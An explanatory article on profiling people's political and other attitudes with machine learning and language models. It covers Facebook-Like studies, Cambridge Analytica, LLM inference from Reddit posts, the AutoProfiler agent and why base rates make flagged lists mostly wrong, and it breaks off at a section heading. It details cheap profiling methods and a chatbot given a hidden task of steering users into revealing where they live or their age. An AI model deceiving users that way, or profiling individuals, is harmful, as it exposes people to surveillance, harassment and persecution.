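# Profiling people by their online attitudes with machine learning: discrimination, targeted attacks, and in-groups and out-groups

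## What profiling by online attitudes is

Attitude profiling means estimating a person's views from their online activity and linking the estimate to that person. The views may concern a party, a religion, a war, a vaccine or another disputed matter, and the person may never have stated them. Political consultants have used the method to choose targets for advertising, researchers use it to follow public opinion, and governments use related tools to watch particular people's accounts. The estimates come from machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Since about 2023, general-purpose language models have made the method cheap enough for almost anyone to try.

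### One account, four steps

Suppose an ordinary woman called Ruth has an account on a large social network. She never posts about politics. She follows a forum for owners of Rivian electric trucks, likes her church's page, comments on Taylor Swift's concerts and argues with strangers about sourdough.

Those follows, likes and comments are the first step, the online trace. Personality researchers call such traces "behavioural residue", according to the systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal*. A trace need not be text. In *Examples of Data Points Used In Profiling*, the British campaign group Privacy International lists studies that worked out political views from search histories, film ratings and the accounts that people follow on Twitter.

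The second step is inference, in which a model takes Ruth's trace and returns an estimate, say an 80% chance that she is a Democrat. The estimate is based only on correlation. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats on Reddit used the words "Rivian" and "Taylor Swift" disproportionately often, so a model would rate a person who uses both as more likely to be a Democrat.

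Somebody then decides that 80% is high enough, and Ruth's record now reads "Democrat", without the 20% chance that she isn't one.

In the last step, someone acts on the profile. A campaign shows Ruth an advert, a recruiter passes her over, or an official opens a file on her. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that US government agencies increasingly use AI tools to monitor the accounts of protesters, students and journalists.

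Ruth, as it happens, has voted Republican all her life. None of the four steps would bring that to light.

Software does not have to perform all four steps. A person can read Ruth's page and write her name on a list, which is profiling without machine learning. Or a model can score a million accounts and an official can then pick ten. These two methods go wrong in different ways, so in any real case it matters which steps a machine carried out.

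It also matters whether a label applies to a post or to a person. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the recommendation code that the platform X has published. The code includes an optional feature in which X's language model, Grok, tags each post as politically left, right or neutral. The code shows that the system receives these tags, but the model and its prompts are secret. X can use the tags to rank and filter a feed, but anyone who adds up the tags on one author's posts also has a label for that author.

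### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that puts an item or a person into one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email. The category it assigns is called a label, such as "spam" for an email or "Democrat" for Ruth. Human raters assign labels too, and researchers usually judge a classifier by how well its labels match the raters' labels or what people have declared about themselves.

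Stance means being for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a policy, a group or a politician. *DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives "We must act now to protect the environment" as an example of a favourable stance towards the environment. Political alignment is a person's general side in politics, such as Democrat or Republican. A person's stance on one target often doesn't indicate their alignment, since many Republicans would agree with that sentence. User-level inference is a prediction about a person based on many posts or connections. One remark about a concert reveals very little about someone, but three hundred remarks on different subjects may reveal more.

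Measuring how well a classifier does takes a worked example. Imagine a local forum with 1,000 members, 50 of whom oppose a vaccination campaign. The base rate, which is how common a view is in the population under search, is 5%. A classifier flags 80 members as opponents, and 40 of those really are. Its precision, the share of people with a given label who belong under it, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The other 40 are false positives: people with a label that does not fit. Its recall, the share of the real opponents whom it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

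F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.62

The share of members classified correctly is a poor measure of this classifier. It wrongly flags 40 members and misses 10 opponents, so it is right about 950 of the 1,000 members. A classifier that flags nobody would also be right about 950, because only 50 members are opponents.

When two categories are equally common, random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.5, which is the baseline for judging published scores. On Reddit comments outside politics, the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 0.606 when it judged single texts and 0.799 when Lee and colleagues pooled its most confident judgements about each person.

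In social psychology, an in-group is a group a person feels part of, and an out-group is one the person sees as outside it. Ruth's church is an in-group for her. If a Republican canvasser from the same church has a printout that lists Ruth as a likely Democrat, the canvasser may place her in the out-group before they speak, even on a point where they agree.

### From Facebook Likes to language models

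The modern history of this profiling starts with Facebook's Like button. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles, their Likes and, in many cases, their answers to psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a volunteer had liked that item. They used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to reduce those columns to 100 scores that capture which Likes tend to go together. For traits with two possible values, such as Democrat or Republican, they then used logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the scores into a probability. For numerical traits such as age, they used linear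 regression, which turns the scores into a number. They fitted each formula on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating until every volunteer had been in the test group.

The model scored 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans, 82% at telling Christians from Muslims, and 88% at telling gay men from straight men. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a random pair, one person from each group, the right way round. Random guessing would score 50%. People often misread these scores as the share of people the model would label correctly in a real population, which also depends on how common each group is and on the chosen cut-off. The political test covered only the 9,752 volunteers who had filled in that part of their Facebook profile, and the average age in the sample was under 26.

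The finding about which Likes were predictive has lasted better than the percentages. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay group or page, so the predictions relied on popular, seemingly uninformative Likes such as "Britney Spears". People who liked "Hello Kitty" were more likely to be Democrats, and "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Avoiding the subject, as Ruth does, was therefore already a weak defence in 2013. Kosinski and colleagues warned in the same paper that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life.

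Political consultants soon took an interest. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, describes how this happened. According to the complaint, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate SCL Elections learned in late 2013 or early 2014 of research at Cambridge University on predicting personality from Likes. They looked for an academic who could turn it into a business and found Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychology researcher. Kogan owned an old Facebook app that could still collect data on the friends of anyone who used it, a permission that Facebook was withdrawing from new apps.

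A survey company then recruited Americans to answer questions through the app for a few dollars each. Half of them at first refused to let it collect their Facebook data. The partners then promised that the app would not download names or other identifying details, but it collected each user's Facebook ID, which identifies their profile. Kogan trained a model on the survey answers and Likes of roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users. He could then score their friends, some 50 to 65 million people who had not taken the survey.

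Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), seized the company's servers and described the later steps. Staff matched the Facebook records of about 30 million people to American voter files by name, date of birth and location. They used software to score these people for partisanship and other traits, then used the scores to find clusters of similar voters as possible targets for political advertising.

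Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data became a public scandal in 2018, and the company filed for bankruptcy that May. In December 2019 the FTC ruled that the company had deceived users to harvest their data for voter profiling. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a separate settlement with the FTC.

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica used mostly off-the-shelf tools, and that some staff privately doubted what their bosses were telling the public. It judged that the accuracy of the company's predictions was "likely much lower" for people outside the training data than for those in it. It could not establish which campaign, if any, had used which of Kogan's data. It also concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because what Kogan passed on concerned American voters. The scandal is good evidence of mass data collection by deceit but poor evidence that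 the labels were right, and the regulators' findings don't settle whether the adverts changed any votes.

Both projects had needed thousands of people whose true answers the modeller already knew. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid over half a million dollars to run the app and analyse what it gathered. Language models removed that cost. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine ready-made models, with no further training, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. The models' first guess was right in up to 85% of cases, at about a hundredth of the cost of human profilers and in a 240th of the time. GPT-4 correctly placed one writer in Melbourne, where drivers make "hook turns", from a single complaint about waiting for one on the way to work.

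The eight attributes did not include political views. Lee and colleagues tested whether models could infer those, again using a plain prompt and no training on users whose party the researchers knew. They attribute the results to the models having already learned, from training on much of the web, which tastes go with which party. One of their two models, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough for people to run on their own computer, where no company can refuse the request.

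### What the method is for, and what its own researchers fear

Most of the scientists who build these tools want to study large groups of people. Becker and colleagues write that stance detection, which automatically sorts texts into for, against and neutral, can help to map public opinion on subjects such as climate change, vaccine hesitancy, government policy and the role of AI in society. A health service that knows which doubts about a vaccine are spreading can answer them without knowing who holds them. Other projects look for abuse. Becker and colleagues cite, for example, a collection of Twitter posts about climate change labelled for both stance and hate speech. Lee and colleagues suggest tracing how a word like "swifties" becomes associated with a political party over time.

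Research on polarisation also looks for patterns across a group, so no individual commenter's opinion matters to it. For *TruthStance*, Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected 523,360 comments from Truth Social, an American network whose users mostly share one political outlook, and used a language model to label the stance of about 108,000 of them. Among direct replies, 72% supported the original post and 12% opposed it. Arguments petered out further down the thread, where 79% of comments six or more replies deep took no clear side.

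Yet the same labels can be sorted by author, as both teams acknowledge. Becker and colleagues warn that others could use stance detection to "identify individuals who are opposed to certain government policies" and persecute them. They consider another use perhaps more pernicious, in which someone learns what a person cares about and bombards them with doctored information to make them more extreme. Ameen and colleagues warn of political profiling, targeted harassment and the automated labelling of individuals or communities.

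Profiling also faces a technical objection, besides the moral one. Becker and colleagues point out that when human raters mark a text as "against", they record the stance they perceive, which may differ from the writer's own. Perceived and true stance tend to correlate across thousands of texts, so the totals remain useful. But the label for any one person can still be wrong, and Becker and colleagues urge caution in using it to make decisions about that person, especially when the stakes are high.

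The safeguards are mostly requests. Becker and colleagues forbid commercial and government use of their data, though their lead author thanks a German state criminal police office for its support. Ameen and colleagues ask others to report results only for groups, and they left usernames out of their paper, but their downloadable files include a separate one on the people who wrote the posts and comments.

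## How a model infers a person's views

Models estimate a person's views from what the person writes, the accounts they follow or like, and the communities they take part in. All three work because tastes, friendships and opinions tend to go together. Lee and colleagues list several reasons researchers have given for this. People befriend others who resemble them, live and work among people like themselves, and pick up habits from those around them. Chance may also play a part, when the first fans of something happen to share a party and later fans copy them. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, add personality as a reason, since someone wary of new experiences may prefer old, familiar television shows and also lean conservative.

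A model works without knowing which of these explanations is right.

### Text and the trained classifier

The older way to infer views from text starts with posts by people whose views the modeller already knows. Software turns each post into numbers, and an algorithm learns which numbers go with which view. The trained classifier then labels new posts with one of those views.

One common way to turn posts into numbers is to count words and give rare words more weight. In the version that Kitchener and colleagues used, a word's weight for one person is

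weight = (share of the person's words that are this word) × (ln((D + 1) ÷ (d + 1)) + 1)

where D is the number of people in the data and d is the number who use the word at all. Among 1,000 people, a word that everyone uses has a second factor of exactly 1. If only nine of them ever write "sourdough", its second factor is about 5.6, so each use of it counts more than five times as much. The classifier then learns a positive or negative value for every word, multiplies it by the weight, and adds up the results.

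Classifiers based on word counts mostly ignore how the words fit together, so a sarcastic sentence looks much like a sincere one. They also need new labelled posts for every new question, because a classifier trained on arguments about abortion is little use for arguments about a war.

### Follows, likes and retweets

A classifier can also use only the accounts connected to a person, without the person's posts. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Your Stance is Exposed!*, compared the two approaches on the same people. They started from a public benchmark of about 4,000 tweets that raters had marked as for, against or neither on one of five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and legal abortion. When they returned to Twitter to collect the writers' other activity, about a quarter of the users were no longer there, which left 1,969 tweets for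 training and 906 for testing. For each remaining user, they collected an average of about 2,550 tweets from the person's own timeline and 1,800 that the person had liked.

They turned this activity into a long list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether a user follows @RichardDawkins. They then trained the same simple type of classifier on each kind of information separately to predict a stance for or against the target. The scores below average the F1 for "in favour" and the F1 for "against".

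| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| The text of the tweet | 0.698 |
| Accounts and websites in the user's own tweets | 0.716 |
| Accounts and websites in tweets the user liked | 0.713 |
| Accounts the user follows | 0.714 |
| Accounts that follow the user | 0.629 |
| The text plus accounts and websites in the user's own tweets | 0.725 |

A list of the accounts someone follows revealed their stance about as well as a tweet in which they discussed the subject. The differences at the top of the table are small, and the gain from combining text with interactions passed one test of statistical significance but failed another. University of Edinburgh's *AI can predict social media users' opinions* (2019), the press release for the study, said that follows and likes are better predictors than what people write, and gave a success rate of "almost 75 per cent" for the two combined.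 The gap behind the first claim is less than 0.02, and the percentage is the F score of 0.725, not a share of people.

Some of the most useful accounts are predictable. Following @RichardDawkins pointed to support for atheism, and following @prolifeyouth pointed to opposition to abortion. Others have no obvious connection with the subject. Mentioning @goodreads, a site for readers, was a sign of support for the feminist movement, and one of the tweets behind this promoted a vampire story. Retweeting the *Telegraph* newspaper was a sign of concern about climate change, even when the story was about Prince Charles's vegetable plot. Hostile interactions can be informative too. Interacting with @realDonaldTrump was among the strongest signs of support for Clinton, because some of her supporters wrote to him to insult him.

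The sets of accounts that a user followed, liked and interacted with overlapped by no more than about 20%, yet each set predicted the user's stance about equally well. A user who hid their likes would therefore still be exposed through their follows.

Aldayel and Magdy conclude that a model can work out the stance of "silent users", who follow and like but never post. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because everyone in the data had tweeted about the target and the researchers just hid the tweet from the classifier. People who tweet about abortion probably follow more campaigners than people who never mention it, so truly silent users may be harder to classify. The researchers also cite earlier work that comes closer to the case of silent users, on attitudes to Muslims after the 2015 Paris attacks. In that study, a model that used people's interactions predicted their later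 attitude with 88% accuracy, even for users who had never discussed the subject before.

Two details of the experiment matter when using such a classifier on individuals. The version that performed best had no "neither" option, so it put every writer on one side or the other, including those the raters had marked as neutral. This raised recall but lowered precision. The climate change classifier had 176 examples in favour to learn from and only 8 against, so it mostly learned to predict "in favour", and most sets of features gave it the same poor score.

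### Forum membership

Kitchener and colleagues tried to predict Reddit users' ideology solely from the forums, called subreddits, that they used. To find people whose views they already knew, they turned to r/PoliticalCompassMemes, a forum where users mock each other's politics. Its members display a tag beside their name, usually based on an online test that places them on two scales, one from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers recorded the tags of 91,000 users, along with up to 1,000 recent posts and 1,000 recent comments from each.

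The rest of the method follows the one Kosinski and colleagues had used on Facebook Likes, with forums instead of Likes and 500 scores instead of 100. The researchers first removed the most popular political forums, and they usually recorded only whether a user had ever been active in a forum.

A model using the forum data placed 82.4% of users on the correct economic side, while always guessing the larger side would have been right 56.1% of the time. The abstract gives the accuracy as "up to 90.63%", but that number is a ranking score like the ones Kosinski and colleagues reported, not a share of users. Using the words of people's comments instead gave 73.2% accuracy, and adding them to the forum data raised the result by less than half a percentage point. On the libertarian-authoritarian scale, the method was 82.0% accurate, only slightly better than the 79.0% it would have achieved by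 always guessing libertarian.

These figures leave out everyone who called themselves a centrist. When the researchers included them, accuracy on the economic scale fell to 57.7%, compared with 36.6% for guessing. They note that an authoritarian government might not mind the lower accuracy, since it may only want to separate clear dissenters from clear loyalists.

The method also needs a lot of activity from each person. The researchers took about 7,000 users, each active in at least 200 forums, and gave the model only a random sample of each person's forums. With ten forums, the model could infer almost nothing. It needed about 80 to reach 80% accuracy, and with 100 it did nearly as well as with all of them. Ruth, the woman with the electric truck and the sourdough, takes part in too few forums for this method to infer much about her.

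Libertarians were the most interested in r/Bitcoin, and users on the economic left were more active in forums about mental illness. Authoritarians seemed less interested in films, video games and sport. The sample is biased, because everyone in it had joined a forum for political jokes and chosen a label to display there. Politics may influence their hobbies more than it does most people's, which would inflate the scores. The researchers also admit that they could not find and remove every political forum.

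### A language model and a short prompt

In both studies, people's writing was a weaker signal of their views than their social connections were. But both analyzed text with word counts and similar techniques, which are far less capable than language models.

Lee and colleagues tested this on two groups. The first was 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had stated a party on their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). They had written 22,265 arguments under 23 headings, such as politics, religion and music.

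Reddit profiles do not state a party, so for the second group the researchers used the forum where a person commented as a substitute. In September 2024 they collected everyone who had commented on the month's most popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats. They dropped users whose comments received more downvotes than upvotes on average, reasoning that partisans upvote their own side, and drew 1,000 people at random from each forum. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and 92% of the time by majority vote. This shows that people in these forums sound like partisans, but it does not confirm how they vote.

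The researchers then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each Reddit user from outside the two source forums. They joined each person's comments in each forum into a single text. This left 1,992 people and 45,960 texts.

The researchers gave each model a prompt of a few sentences. It told the model to infer from a text whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, reply with one of the two names, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, needed nothing more. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B often got the format of the reply wrong until the researchers added two sample answers.

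The models had modest success at inferring a writer's party from a single text. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534, where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o did no better than guessing when it gave its lowest confidence, but scored above 0.8 when it gave its highest. So although most texts reveal little about a writer's party, the model can usually pick out the few that reveal a lot.

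### From many posts to one verdict

Profiling a person means turning many such judgements into one. Lee and colleagues compared three rules for doing this:

- **Majority vote** takes the party that the model named most often and ignores confidence.
- **The confidence-weighted average** counts each Republican verdict as 1 and each Democratic verdict as 0, multiplies each by its confidence, and divides the sum by the total confidence. A result above 0.5 means Republican.
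- **The maximum-confidence rule** keeps only the texts that share the highest confidence and takes a majority vote among those.

Suppose Ruth starts to write about her church and about deer hunting, and a model reads five of her posts.

| Subject of the post | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Her church | Republican | 5 |
| Deer hunting | Republican | 4 |
| Her electric truck | Democrat | 2 |
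| A Taylor Swift concert | Democrat | 2 |
| Sourdough | Democrat | 1 |

A majority vote labels Ruth a Democrat, by three posts to two. The weighted average is (5 + 4) ÷ (5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64, which labels her a Republican. The maximum-confidence rule uses only the post about her church and also labels her a Republican. Ruth votes Republican, so the two rules that use confidence are right. If she were a Democrat who attends a conservative church, that post would have made both of them wrong.

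In the experiments, the maximum-confidence rule gave the best score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit with this rule when political texts were left out. On political texts alone, it scored about 0.75 and 0.83, respectively.

The rule ignores almost everything a person has written. For the non-political Reddit texts, GPT-4o based its verdict on an average of 2.4 texts out of 21 per person. A hundred bland comments therefore do little to hide a person's views if they have also made one revealing remark.

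Some of the texts counted as non-political are about politics. Lee and colleagues classed everything outside the "Politics" heading as general, and for Reddit they had GPT-4o assign forums to headings based on the forums' descriptions. The general forums include r/FOXNEWS, r/climateskeptics, r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/MarchAgainstNazis. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on half of the users, training a separate classifier to find political texts under the general headings and removing those texts. GPT-4o then scored 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. These scores better indicate how much non-political texts alone reveal about a person's views.

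They also compared the language models with older classifiers, including ones based on word counts like those described above. In each of five rounds they trained the older classifiers on four fifths of the data and tested every method on the remaining fifth. That probably left fewer texts per person, which would explain why GPT-4o's scores are lower here. These are the scores for whole people, on general texts only:

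| Method | Rule | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best older classifier | Majority vote | 0.599 | 0.619 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | 0.612 | 0.529 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maximum confidence | 0.617 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4o | Majority vote | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | Maximum confidence | 0.649 | 0.689 |

When every method follows the same rule, GPT-4o is only slightly ahead, and Llama does worse on Reddit than the best older method. Most of GPT-4o's lead on Reddit comes from its confidence scores. The researchers did not use confidence scores for the older classifiers, saying that those classifiers don't produce any, but one of them, logistic regression, does produce a probability. The comparison therefore slightly favours the language models. Their main advantage is still that they needed no labelled texts.

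Everyone in both groups had signalled a party preference, either on a profile or by getting upvotes in a partisan forum, so the scores may not apply to people who keep their politics private.

### Which subjects reveal most

On Debate.org, what people wrote about religion was nearly as revealing as what they wrote about politics. GPT-4o scored 0.742 for religion and 0.750 for politics, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites, so it seems to depend on the subjects. The main difference was that entertainment revealed more on Reddit. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the Reddit comments are more recent and lifestyle has become more political.

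They found that a subject tends to be more revealing when its language resembles political language and when the people who discuss it also discuss politics. On Debate.org, both had a moderate correlation with the scores, between about 0.5 and 0.6. The two are hard to separate because people who argue about politics use the same vocabulary when they discuss other subjects.

The researchers also found that GPT-4o's confidence about a writer's party varied with individual words. In discussions of cars, it was more confident when the text contained "Tesla" than when it contained "car". It was also more confident when discussions of music contained "Taylor Swift" and discussions of entertainment contained "boomer". Both parties used some of the most informative words about equally often, including "abortion" in discussions of health and "minimum wage" in discussions of economics. Counting these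 words would not separate the parties, so the model must be drawing on what people say around them.

People are bad at spotting such clues in advance. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked them what a language model could infer about the writer. The participants did only slightly better than chance.

### Newer models and longer histories

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026. Lee and colleagues call for tests on a wider range of models. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, tested seven, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models are only slightly more recent, but the study also examines how a person's history affects a model's interpretation of a single post.

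The data came from an old American forum, politics.com, whose users had stated their politics. The researchers kept only the users who were clearly left or right, which gave them 56,035 posts by 257 people. A language model used 70% of each person's posts to write a profile of their likely leaning, favourite subjects, tone, and whom they tended to support or criticise. The researchers kept the remaining posts for testing. They then asked each model to label 200 single posts as left or right, first without the profile and then with it.

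The profile is meant to help a model tell whether a remark like "Great, another tax cut for the rich" is sincere or sarcastic. Every model was more accurate with profiles, scoring between 53.5% and 74%, compared with between 34% and 42.5% without them. Grok-2 gained most. But random guessing between left and right would be correct about half the time, so scores as low as 34% suggest a problem with the test without profiles, perhaps that the models often avoided picking a side. The gains are therefore probably exaggerated.

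The 74% is easier to interpret, but with only 200 posts, its margin of error is about six points either way. Researchers using the same forum reached 68.5% in 2008 with a simple classifier and a record of who quoted whom. The profile also included a judgement of the person's leaning, so a model labelling the post could repeat that judgement.

Sucu and colleagues found that a model needed few of a person's posts to infer their views, which is useful to a profiler. They tried five ways of choosing the posts, including random choice, the newest posts and the longest posts. Choosing posts with many political words worked best, and 10 to 20 of those were nearly as good as 50.

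Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same profiling system with GPT-4 and with GPT-5 in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. GPT-5 was more accurate on all eight personal attributes, by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Inferring a person's political party is a different task, but if it follows the same pattern, newer models will be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, and how much people reveal will often limit their accuracy.

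### What it costs and who can do it

The work on personal attributes also gives the best figures for cost. It began with a test on Reddit comments by Staab and colleagues. To get correct answers to test the models against, they spent about 112 hours reading 5,814 comments and noting what they could work out about each writer. They could see which forum each comment came from, and they used a search engine for the hardest cases. The models had only the text, but GPT-4 and its rivals came close to the human readers. The best model's first three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time.

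An answer counted as right here if it matched what a careful human reader had concluded, which may not be true of the writer. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal matters, so a random selection of Reddit comments would probably give the models less personal information.

Staab and colleagues also described a way to obtain the text. The operator of a chatbot can give it a public task, such as helping with travel plans, and a hidden task of steering the conversation with friendly questions towards answers that reveal where the user lives or how old they are. This worked in a simulation, and it would expose people who never post in public.

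At first, these methods required a lot of human work. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, most research automates only the inference. People prepare the data, which is often cleaner than real posts, and decide in advance which attributes to look for.

Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler to automate those steps as well. It divides the work among four copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. The first plans the job and decides when there is enough material. The second downloads a user's posts through the platform's official interface, in batches of ten. The third looks for personal details and records each one with a confidence from 1 to 5 and the evidence for it. The fourth compares new details with the profile so far and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain. The system doesn't need a list of attributes to look for.

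The researchers ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 details per person, from jobs and locations to health and family. One user gave away their height by complaining about the lack of space in a Mazda Miata. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one that the system had given a confidence of 4 or 5. They could only check the details against the posts, because they did not know who the users were.

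On a separate set of 300 invented people, whose details the researchers knew, AutoProfiler was more accurate than the single prompt that Staab and colleagues had used. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 95.4% on occupation and from 69.4% to 80.6% on age. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers replaced a tenth of each person's comments with somebody else's.

Du and colleagues' method profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds for $0.59, whereas a human profiler would need about an hour. At that rate, someone could profile the 1,000 members of a local forum in a little over eight hours for $590. Du and colleagues consider their cost estimate conservative because it uses GPT-4's prices and cheaper models exist. They assume an attacker with no expertise in profiling and no knowledge of the subjects the target discusses. They have published their prompts but are releasing only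 an altered version of the code, to stop people from using it directly on real accounts. They also showed that such profiles can help identify the person behind a pseudonym.

AutoProfiler did not score people on their politics, but inferring a person's party is simpler because the question is fixed in advance and has two possible answers. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used for it would fit on a postcard. Someone who can copy a person's comments into a chatbot can already do a crude version by hand, and a language model can write the short program needed to do it to thousands of people.

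All these text-based methods are limited mainly by how much people post. Du and colleagues say their system works less well on people who seldom join in. For them, follows and likes are still the better source.

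## How often the inferred labels are wrong

Most tests of attitude profiling, including those by Lee and colleagues and by Kitchener and colleagues, use people who have already made their politics visible, because researchers can only check a model's guess if they know the right answer. These people are also the easiest to classify, so a profiler who runs the same software on ordinary accounts should expect more mistakes.

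### Politicians, partisans and everyone else

*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) measured how often inferred political labels are wrong. The study used the latest 1,000 tweets, collected in May 2012, from each member of three groups of Americans. One group was state governors and members of Congress, and another was people whose profiles declared a party or called them liberal or conservative.

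The third group, which the researchers called "modest" users, took the most work. They started with 10,000 users whose profiles mentioned no party, and paid workers to read up to ten political tweets by each user. They found those tweets by searching for hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, because partisan hashtags would have favored users whose party was easy to identify. Five workers judged each user, and the researchers kept only those whom at least three assigned to the same party. About 3% of the 10,000 met this standard.

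They then trained and tested a standard classifier of the time on each group separately.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Overlap between the topics of the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 37% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | 84% | 48% |
| "Modest" users | 262 | 68% | 61% |

The last column helps explain the fall. Republican and Democratic politicians talk about different things in different words, while ordinary supporters of the two parties mostly don't. The hashtag #obamacare was the fifth most common among the politicians and the 4,113th among the modest users.

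The classifier's 68% accuracy was only about 8 percentage points better than always guessing "Democrat". That guess would have been right 60% of the time, because 157 of the 262 modest users were Democrats. These users had also said enough about politics for strangers to agree on their party. Most of the original 10,000 had not, and nobody knows how well the classifier would have done on them.

Politicians' party is public, so a profiler might train a model on them and apply it to everybody else. Cohen and Ruths trained models on one group and tested them on another, in every combination, and accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%. They concluded that earlier studies, including one of their own, had overstated their accuracy.

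### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Language models classify political statements much more accurately than the software of 2012 did. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, on pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The model told them apart 98% of the time, and it scored 84.5% on statements derived from a survey of Harris and Trump supporters. But the test statements were clearly worded and about political subjects, and most accounts contain few statements like that.

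A fairer test would use people who were not chosen for their politics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It used 1,384 Twitter accounts whose owners, mostly in Europe and North America, had described their own politics in a 2018 survey. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, received only each account's username, which they could look up on the web, and had to classify the owner as liberal, moderate or conservative.

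The models got people's politics wrong more often than their age, gender or social class. The o3 model was right about politics less than half the time. GPT-4o was right more than half the time, but did significantly worse on conservatives than on liberals or moderates.

Alizadeh and colleagues point out that random guessing among three categories would be right only a third of the time. That is a weak baseline, because "moderate" covered three of the survey's five answers, including "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative". A program that labeled everyone "moderate" might also have done well. But the survey answers were about seven years old, so some apparent mistakes may come from people having changed their minds.

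On this evidence the gap between partisans and ordinary users was still there in 2025, though models newer than o3 may have narrowed it.

### A rare view among a million people

Even if a classifier worked equally well on everyone, most of the people it flagged could be labeled wrongly when the view it looks for is rare. Suppose an agency searches a million accounts for a view that 1% of the owners hold, using a classifier that is right 90% of the time both about people who hold the view and about people who don't. It would correctly flag 9,000 of the 10,000 people who hold the view and wrongly flag 99,000 of the 990,000 who don't.

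If an agency screens a million people for a view that 10,000 of them hold, using a classifier that correctly labels 90% of holders and 90% of everyone else, it will flag 9,000 holders and wrongly flag 99,000 of the other 990,000 people. Of the 108,000 people flagged, eleven out of every twelve don't hold the view, a precision of 8.3%.

In general,

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is the recall, and f is the share of non-holders whom the classifier flags by mistake. When b is small, almost everything depends on f. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the accuracy on non-holders.

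| Accuracy on non-holders | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 99.9% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |

So a classifier that makes only one mistake per hundred innocent people still produces a list on which most names are wrong.

This doesn't show up in tests with two equal groups. If the first classifier is run on 500 people who hold the view and 500 who don't, it flags 450 holders and 50 non-holders, for a precision of 90%. Lee and colleagues used near-equal groups, which are sensible for comparing methods but don't show how well a search for a rare view would work.

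The ranking scores that Kosinski and colleagues reported for Facebook Likes also don't reflect how common each group is, because they always compare one person from each group. Ram, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Extreme Ideologies in Shifting Landscapes*, report a ranking score of 0.95 for their method of detecting ideology, which they also use to pick out far-right users. A score of this kind is the same whether far-right users are half of the accounts or one in a thousand.

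This matters most in searches for dissidents or extremists, who are rare by definition, and much less for party labels in a country whose voters split roughly in half. Wrongly flagging someone as a dissident or extremist can also harm them more than a misdirected advert would.

### Where the mistakes come from

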